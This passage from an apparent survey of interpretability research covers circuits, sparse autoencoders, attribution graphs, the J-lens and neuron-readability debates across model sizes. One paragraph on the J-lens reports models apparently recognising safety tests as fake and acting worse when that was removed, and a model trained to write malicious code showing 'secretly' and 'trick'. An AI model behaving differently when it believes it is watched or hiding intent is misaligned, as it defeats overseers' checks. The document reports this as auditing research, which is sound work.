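When the output is a single score, the entry in row *i* and column *j* of *M* estimates how much adding what is distinctive about prompt *i* to prompt *j* would change the output on prompt *j*. A standard decomposition of *M* finds the few directions behind most of these effects. Schiffman then tests these directions, the core, by keeping only them, removing them, or reversing the activations along them.

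Schiffman tried this on GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. For subject–verb agreement, he defined the output as the combined logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was". In every model, a single direction in a late layer was enough to change the agreement. In one example, reversing it on "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised "are" from 6% to 75%. When he reversed the direction while the models wrote freely, they produced errors such as "artificial intelligence have", although he had not used "have" to find the direction.

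IOI was harder. A core at the last word alone could control the answer, but removing it did little damage, so Schiffman had to combine it with a core at the repeated name, totaling 16 to 143 directions depending on the model. The table gives the probability that the model's score correctly ranks a pair of prompts with opposite answers, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 0 means the answers are reversed.

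| Change to the activations | Agreement, one direction | IOI, two cores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the core | at least 0.91 | above 0.99 |
| Remove the core | at most 0.25 | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| Reverse the core | at most 0.10 | below 0.07, at either site |

Schiffman also compared the cores between models. Along the agreement direction, the same prompts fell in similar places, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 in comparisons involving the other families. For IOI, he fitted a matrix that predicts how the core at the last word responds to a change at the repeated name. Each model's own matrix explained 77% of the response on average. A matrix from another model explained 60% after he aligned the two models' activations, and about 0% when he scrambled the alignment.

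The agreement result is less surprising. Any model that gets the verb right must distinguish singular from plural subjects, so all six models should have some direction that tracks number. The borrowed matrix is stronger evidence because it concerns how one stage of the computation affects the next, but it does not show that Qwen2.5 has name movers or S-inhibition heads. A core describes what information passes through a layer, and different heads could produce or use the same information. Schiffman accepts that showing a set of directions to be necessary, sufficient and controllable does not fully describe a mechanism. He also writes that circuit tracing on IOI has not generalised beyond GPT-2 medium, which is too pessimistic given what Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia.

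### The distance to frontier models

Developers of the leading closed models mostly do not publish parameter counts, so the best available reference for size is a large open model such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Study | Largest model examined internally | Evidence at that size | Kimi K3 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trott | 410 million | attention patterns | 6,800 |
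| Tigges and colleagues | 2.8 billion | a circuit, by ablation | 1,000 |
| Olsson and colleagues | 13 billion | heads' behaviour, without ablation | 215 |
| Schiffman | 32 billion | directions, by ablation | 88 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 70 billion | heads, partly explained | 40 |

None of the three studies that examined models with more than 2.8 billion parameters traced a whole circuit in those models. The gap is therefore about a thousandfold for circuits whose steps researchers have checked one by one.

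Total size overstates the difference in scale for mixture-of-experts models. Muse Spark Open, for example, uses 42 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Chinchilla's 70 billion. But the models in the table are all dense, so they have no router, the part of the network that chooses the experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a mechanism could be split between experts, with different tokens passing through different parts of it, and none of these studies could have detected that.

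Current models are also trained on far more text than Pythia was, and then receive further training. The five studies examined only what models learn from predicting text, so they did not test whether a circuit remains after that further training.

Comparing sizes also restricts the choice of task. A researcher who wants to follow a mechanism from 160 million parameters upwards must pick a task that the smallest model can do, such as choosing between two names. Small models lack the abilities that set frontier models apart, so a suite like Pythia cannot show how those abilities work.

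## Sparse autoencoders from one-layer models to frontier models

Researchers can develop a method on a small model and then apply it to a large one with abilities that the small one lacks. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented example. In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers showed that SAEs work on a one-layer transformer. By June 2024, Anthropic had applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had applied them to GPT-4. It is much less clear how much of these large models the SAEs explain.

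### Encoding and decoding an activation

An SAE tries to undo superposition, the overlap between the directions of a network's features. It takes an activation vector *x* from a trained model, turns it into a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds *x* from that list. The version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Monosemanticity* is:

```
encode:  fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)         one number per feature
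decode:  x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …
loss:    ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)
```

Each *dᵢ* is a vector of length 1 that gives a feature's direction, and *fᵢ* is how active that feature is. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, weighted by the constant *λ*. Training needs no labels, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it.

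Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the model uses three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

```
d₁ = (1, 0)     d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)     d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

If feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87). The decoder can rebuild this vector from the feature values (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) or (4, 3, 2), because the three directions add up to zero. With *λ* = 0.1, the penalties are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so the loss is lowest for (2, 1, 0), the true values.

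The encoder still has to find those values in a single step. If it just measures how far the activation points along each direction, it gets 1.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, because interference from feature 1 exactly cancels feature 2. The rebuilt vector is (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75. If feature 1 is active alone, the same encoder makes no error. SAEs, like superposition itself, therefore work best when few features are active together.

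A slower search over combinations of features would make fewer mistakes. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods but preferred the SAE, partly because they could train it on billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model cannot access.

### A language model with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP layer has 512 neurons, and called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". It took little compute to train, and each feature's effect on the logits was almost linear, so they could see which tokens the feature makes more likely. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, focusing on one with 4,096 features. Toy models, where they knew the right answer, had been crucial for getting the method to work.

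One feature responds to Arabic script. The script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No neuron is equivalent to this feature. The researchers searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found only one piece of Arabic text. An SAE for a second transformer, which was trained from a different random starting point, had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91).

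They chose that feature because it was easy to check. For a fairer picture, one researcher rated samples on a scale up to 14 without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not even guess what the typical neuron represented.

To measure how much the SAE leaves out, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. This raised the loss by 21% of the increase caused by deleting the layer's output, so the SAE recovered 79% of the layer's benefit. The largest dictionary, with 256 features per neuron, recovered 94.5%.

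Researchers outside the large companies developed the same method in parallel. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had published an interim report on it, and Bricken and colleagues credit them with focusing on SAEs first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied it to small Pythia models. In an early version of their work, on a six-layer model, the features were again much easier to interpret than the neurons. According to their acknowledgments, the project relied on the MATS programme, two grants, donated computing, and free credits for an OpenAI model that wrote explanations of the features. Newcomers thus helped start a line of research that the leading companies then took up.

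### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was not obvious that SAEs would work on large models. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters for a layer of 10,000 neurons. They thought training it might cost more than training the model itself.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on residual stream activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model. The residual stream is narrower than the MLP layer, which helped keep the compute manageable. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

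Many of the features are more abstract than "Arabic script". One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others respond to sarcasm, errors in code or deception. Changing a feature's value changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched the interpretation.

In Sonnet, features can also be intermediate steps in a computation, whereas in the one-layer model they act almost directly on the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and compared the logits for "sad" and "happy". The two features that most favoured "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness feature was already active on "John feels", so the model had apparently inferred the emotion before naming it.

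Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring too much from the features for deception and other dangerous behaviour. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar, so finding one is no evidence that the model lies.

The dictionaries are also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They worked out roughly when a concept gets its own feature:

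```
even chance of a feature  ≈  concept's frequency is 1 / (number of working features)
```

The largest SAE had only about 12 million working features. The other 65% never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features. The model can still represent a rare concept through a combination of features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City.

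### How much of GPT-4 an SAE captures

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) addressed both the wasted features and a side effect of the standard loss, whose penalty makes every feature weaker than it should be. In the example above, with feature 1 alone at strength 2, the loss is lowest when the SAE reports 1.95. The paper removed the penalty and instead kept only the *k* most active features for each token, setting the rest to zero. With this and two changes to training, only 7% of the features in its largest SAE were dead, compared with up to 90% without countermeasures.

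"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" develops its method on GPT-2 small and a series of larger models up to GPT-4, for which it trains an SAE with 16 million features. It reports qualitatively similar results on GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 series wherever it tests both. This is direct evidence that the method carries over to larger models, although the paper runs some of its most informative checks, such as whether simple explanations fit the features, only on GPT-2 small.

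When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because it compares the SAE with deleting the entire residual stream at that layer, which wrecks the model. They therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE inserted, and found that it would take only 10% of what GPT-4 took. The part that the SAE failed to reconstruct evidently contained much of what GPT-4 had learned.

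| Model | Features in the SAE | Dead features | How well it rebuilds the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (Bricken and colleagues) | 4,096 | 4% | recovers 79% of the MLP layer's benefit |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 34 million | 65% | explains at least 65% of the variance |
| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | 16 million | 7% | leaves a model worth 10% of the original training computation |

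The last column uses three different measures, so it does not show which SAE is best. Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes directly and found that, for a fixed number of active features, larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error and benefited less from added features. Gao and colleagues also say that many of the features in GPT-4 still respond to unrelated things.

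### What the one-layer model predicted

The small model gave a good indication of what features in a larger model would look like. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 features, one feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded English text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues also expected many features to be so rare that finding them would take enormous amounts of data, which is consistent with the missing features for London boroughs.

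Nanda's replication was an early sign that many SAE features could be wasted. He trained an SAE on another one-layer model, and more than half of its features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features responded to the same direction, which he could not interpret.

The toy models predicted the arrangement of features less well. In the simplest of them, features push one another apart and end up evenly spaced. In a one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues instead found clusters of related features, which they attribute partly to features that make the same tokens more likely. They concluded that the theory was "missing something crucial". Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, has the same kind of clusters, with features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

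None of this showed how much of a large model an SAE would miss. Bricken and colleagues expected engineering to be the main obstacle. It went better than they feared, but the SAEs still left out much of what the models do.

### From features to attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku to try to show how one feature leads to another, which a list of active features does not explain. They replaced the MLP layers with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activations. For each prompt, they kept the model's own attention weights fixed and corrected for the transcoder's errors, so that the replacement's output matched the model's. They could then calculate each feature's direct effect on every later feature, and the graph shows the effects that matter most.

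For example, when Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changes the answer to "Sacramento". Researchers had previously managed step-by-step accounts like this only in much smaller models. But this example, like the addition one, comes from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they cannot explain why a head attended where it did, which was the main part of the explanation for the two-name task in GPT-2 small.

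### Random networks, simple probes and repeated runs

Researchers cannot read through millions of features, so they use language models to interpret them. One model writes an explanation of a feature from examples, and a model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in new text. Accurate predictions suggest that the feature has a clear meaning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether accurate predictions also show that the model being studied learned something.

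Researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random versions scored about the same on the automated test and on how well the SAE rebuilt the activations. In the largest model, their scores overlapped at every depth. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the score on the automated test fell almost to chance.

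An SAE can find a feature that is active on the word "dog" even in a network with random weights. The word enters the network as the same vector every time, and later layers scramble that vector without necessarily erasing it. The explanation "active on the word dog" is correct and scores highly, although the network has learned nothing about dogs.

Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, whereas in the random models they did not. Trained models therefore have richer features, but the usual scores do not reflect this.

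Someone who validated the automated score only on tiny models would have trusted it too much on bigger ones. When Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer, most of the resulting features either responded to single tokens or made no sense. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap between trained and random versions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia, but it narrowed as the models grew.

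The result weakens claims that rest on average scores alone, but not experiments in which changing a feature changes the text a model produces, since a random network produces no sensible text.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the model's activations worked better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than probes that used SAE features. But a probe needs labelled examples, so an SAE might still help researchers find something they hadn't thought to look for.

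In the same year, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that the SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. An individual feature may still be real, and the Arabic-script feature appeared even in two separately trained transformers. But a single dictionary is evidently not the definitive list of a model's features, much as a single search does not find the definitive circuit for a task.

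### Reading Claude's unspoken words in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which relies mainly on a different tool. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a refinement of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding partway through a model. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which is a poor assumption for early layers. The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix *J* for each layer:

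```
J       = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at this layer)
lens(h) = softmax(unembedding × normalise(J h))
```

The derivative measures how a small change at one layer would alter the final residual stream, at the same token position or a later one. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. Multiplying an activation *h* by *J* and then applying the model's unembedding ranks the words that *h* tends to make the model output, immediately or later. If *J* is the identity matrix, this method is the same as the logit lens.

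In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copied word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. It answered "Soccer", but when the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby".

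They use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few such word directions can rebuild. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but it strongly influenced what the model could report. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 to 7% of the total, and the rest. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account, compares this to the small share of brain activity that a person can describe and control. The full paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

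The researchers also used the lens to check models for bad behaviour. During some safety tests, words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, which suggests that the model had recognised it was being tested. Removing those representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Checking models this way is closer to the practical use SAE researchers had hoped for than cataloguing features is, but these examples do not show how often the lens would miss a hidden intention.

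The J-lens has a narrower scope than an SAE. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. It also leaves at least 90% of the activation unexplained. But it needs no dictionary of millions of features, and each of its directions already has a label. It still uses the idea behind SAEs, since the paper describes the J-space as sparse combinations of directions, usually at most 25, drawn from a set with more directions than dimensions.

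Most of the experiments used Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and some on Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot repeat them, because Anthropic does not release the weights. But Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readings for open models. The method requires only derivatives and a modest set of prompts, so a newcomer could compute the lens for GPT-2 small.

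## Reading single neurons in small and large models

Researchers turned to SAEs because they had concluded that a model's own neurons were too muddled to interpret. They based this conclusion mostly on an early image model and on language models that are small by current standards. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the conclusion was wrong, though he had helped establish it.

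### How neurons got their reputation

The best-known example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used it as an example in *Zoom In*. They also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer, and interpreted this as superposition.

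Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023, Steven Bills, Cammarata and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. By their most generous measure, about 5,200 neurons (1.7%) were interpretable. In the same year, the typical neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

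Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2023. They studied seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes that could read only one or a few neurons at a time. If a one-neuron probe reliably recognises French text, that neuron is a good French detector. They found such a neuron, along with others that fired on several unrelated phrases. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, a hint that their neurons might be easier to read, although a neuron that detects French well may also respond to other things.

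### The V-shape and recursive generalization

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata revisited the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in a car seen at an angle. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. These extra cases matter because a description that only has to fit cats and cars is easier to arrive at by luck.

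Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the new version clarifies that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. The earlier text, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his Substack, said that it was not a cat-and-car neuron. So whether the neuron counts as having one meaning or two can depend on how the researcher words the description.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things. Superposition, by contrast, would combine features in a neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, whether or not they are related.

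The two explanations predict different changes during training, so Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They grew into neighbouring concepts. He also modernised the architecture without changing the model's size or training data. He had found almost no readable neurons in the original's last layer, but he rates 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version as easy to interpret. He now says that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that seemed to contain a car feature, and he knows of no second published example.

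Cammarata trained versions of the new model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If language models behave the same way, a small model's neurons should be less specific than a large model's but no more arbitrary. Whether they do is very uncertain, since these are image models and Cammarata judged the neurons himself.

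### Why the percentages are not comparable

Press coverage presented three figures together. The 70% figure comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and the other two come from Cammarata's essay.

| Audit | Model | What was counted | Standard | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | all 307,200 neurons | an automated score | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
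| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles | one main job | about 90% |

Sampling error is a minor problem, at about 4 percentage points either way with 500 neurons. The larger problem is that the standard changed. In 2023 an explanation had to predict the neuron's activity, and it could fail because GPT-4 explained the neuron badly. In 2026 the question was whether the neuron has one main meaning, and Cammarata had much better AI tools for finding it. One of his examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions. It often fired when the next word was going to be "boat", which the tool missed because it only analyzed earlier words.

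The 90% also counts something different. In recent models such as Qwen3, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream *x*:

```
activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)
```

SiLU pushes most negative values towards zero, but the second reading can have either sign. If the gate reading is 3 and the second reading is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the second reading is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it. The neuron therefore has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. GPT-2's neurons have no second reading and their activations barely go below zero, so they effectively have one pole each.

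If 90% of poles have a single function, then between 80 and 90% of neurons have a single function at each pole. Many of those neurons may have a different function for each sign, so they might fail the test used on the GPT-2 XL neurons if each neuron were judged as a whole.

Cammarata admits that the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures also depends on how far the auditor looks into weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates the share at about 97%, though from small samples.

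Mowshowitz thinks the essay is good work but overhyped, and says the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The two figures for GPT-2 XL are more useful because the model's weights have not changed since 2019, so the whole difference must come from the tools and the standard for calling a neuron readable. At least in that model, size cannot explain why so few neurons looked readable in 2023.

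### Removing and predicting neurons in Qwen3.6

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, to test whether neurons matter mainly when they fire strongly, and whether a short description can specify when that happens. Curt Tigges also led the study of circuits across Pythia sizes.

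In each layer, the model's router sends each token to experts with a total of 4,096 neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these activations to zero, which left 320, raised the loss by 2.9%. A small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability, as Gao and colleagues found when they inserted an SAE into GPT-4, so converting this figure into training compute would make it more informative.

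Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits they take part in, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Counting a neuron's meanings by its modes is stricter than counting them by the texts that activate it, because modes depend on what the model does with the neuron's output.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a judge model used the descriptions in two tests:

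- **Detection.** The judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, compared with random text. Random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "American places" might do nearly as well, and passages about Utah would be a harder test.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activity token by token, and the researchers used these predictions to replace the activity they had removed. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair.

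The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture at least part of what activates these neurons. But Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their results mostly concern activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

### More neurons to read as models grow

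The companion's ablation figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026), a pseudonymous and unreviewed post, reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Family (dense models) | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
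|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, which fits what Gurnee and colleagues saw in 2023. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma had a perfect label, fully explaining one token would involve 286,000 of them. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

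The post also found that Goodfire's count omitted the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more specialised than they are, because each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the input token.

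### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata partly anticipates this in his essay. He says that the exact score matters little, that he kept it because early reviewers felt lost without a number, and that why several things share a neuron matters more. This is a fair answer if the aim is to understand how networks learn, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether a neuron's label is safe to rely on.

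*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provides some support from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels and on another about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, although it looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They read the outputs with the J-lens, which mostly finds concepts that fit in one token, so they may have missed some.

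Nanda also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that explaining part of a neuron's behaviour cannot guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and labelling neurons one at a time would not reveal this. The companion's study of circuits is a step towards an answer, but its simulations still left 27% of the repairable damage unrepaired, even where neurons fire strongly.

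The texts the researchers used also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, because people want interpretability most when a model behaves unexpectedly. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

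Neurons have done reasonably well in early practical tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

Head Topics quotes academics who warn that Cammarata's findings have not been peer-reviewed. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the idea that people can understand neural networks, and IBTimes UK reports that the company reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February. Neither point shows that the claims are wrong. Anyone can download the Qwen models and repeat the measurements, as inneratom-ai has begun to do. The group says it will test the 90% figure next.

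### If the claim holds, and if it fails

If most neurons are readable, researchers gave up too soon on reading them in small models. A newcomer could then sample 500 of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons and study them on a laptop with an AI assistant, without training an SAE.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons. If this is right, the toy models of superposition would lose some of their relevance. The toy network that stores many features in a few dimensions would still be a useful model of the residual stream, and Liu and colleagues' evidence about token directions would still hold. But the network that computes absolute values with shared neurons would be a poor guide to real MLP layers.

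If the claim fails, perhaps because independent raters find many more unrelated meanings than Cammarata did, then the small models were an accurate guide to how hard single neurons are to read in large models, and the case for SAEs is unchanged. People could still use the neurons with clear meanings but could not assume that the next neuron they examined would be readable.

Comparing neurons in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B would not settle whether neurons become easier to read as models grow, because the two models differ in architecture and training as well as size. The Pythia suite, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, could help. Raters could judge neurons sampled from every size by one standard, without knowing which model each neuron came from. If the share of readable neurons rose steadily with size, that would be good evidence that small models make neurons look less readable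 than they are in large ones.

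## Tiny networks as tests of interpretability methods

Nobody knows the right description of a neuron in a language model, so even a blind comparison of neurons across the Pythia models would depend on the raters' judgement. Very small networks can avoid this problem. A researcher can build one with a known mechanism, or pick one so small that a computer can check every candidate explanation, and then see whether an interpretability method gives the right answer. The same mechanism doesn't have to exist in any large model, because the experiment tests the method.

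### Transformers with a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that translates programs written in RASP, a small language for the operations a transformer can perform, into a transformer's weights. One program calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP layer marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. For "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The compiler sets the weights without training, so the network's workings are known.

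A researcher can test a method for finding circuits by having it rank a network's connections by importance. The usual score is the probability that a random connection from the known circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. Suppose the circuit contains two of a network's six connections and the method ranks them first and third. Then seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, for a score of 0.875, compared with 0.5 on average for guessing.

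Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover a compiled transformer's original program from its weights. The network reproduced over 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it wrote did the same thing as the originals.

Tracr's networks are unrealistically tidy, though. Most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition, so a method might succeed only because of the tidiness. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more ordinary transformers to follow known circuits. For the program that counts "x"s, they would assign the marking step to one MLP layer and the averaging step to one attention head, leaving the other heads spare. Training then uses activation patching:

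1. Run the transformer on "a a x a", where the correct final answer is 0.25.
2. Replace the MLP layer's output with its output on "x x x a". The same swap in the program gives 0.75, and training penalises the transformer for any other answer.
3. Go back to the original run and replace a spare head's output instead. The answer should stay at 0.25, and training penalises any change.

Without the third step, spare components often performed part of the computation. Even with that step, some spare components still affected the output when the researchers set them to zero, so the circuit is not known exactly.

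InterpBench has 86 of these models, including one with a simplified version of GPT-2 small's two-name circuit. Gupta and colleagues built it in the MATS programme. Most of the models took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics card. On 16 of them, ACDC was clearly better at finding the circuits than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network to switch off. Earlier comparisons, some on circuits people had found by hand, had shown little difference between the two methods. Basic attribution patching did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

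This ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. Subnetwork probing and attribution patching both rely on gradients, and the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training continued until every patch in the validation data gave the right answer.

### Several explanations that pass

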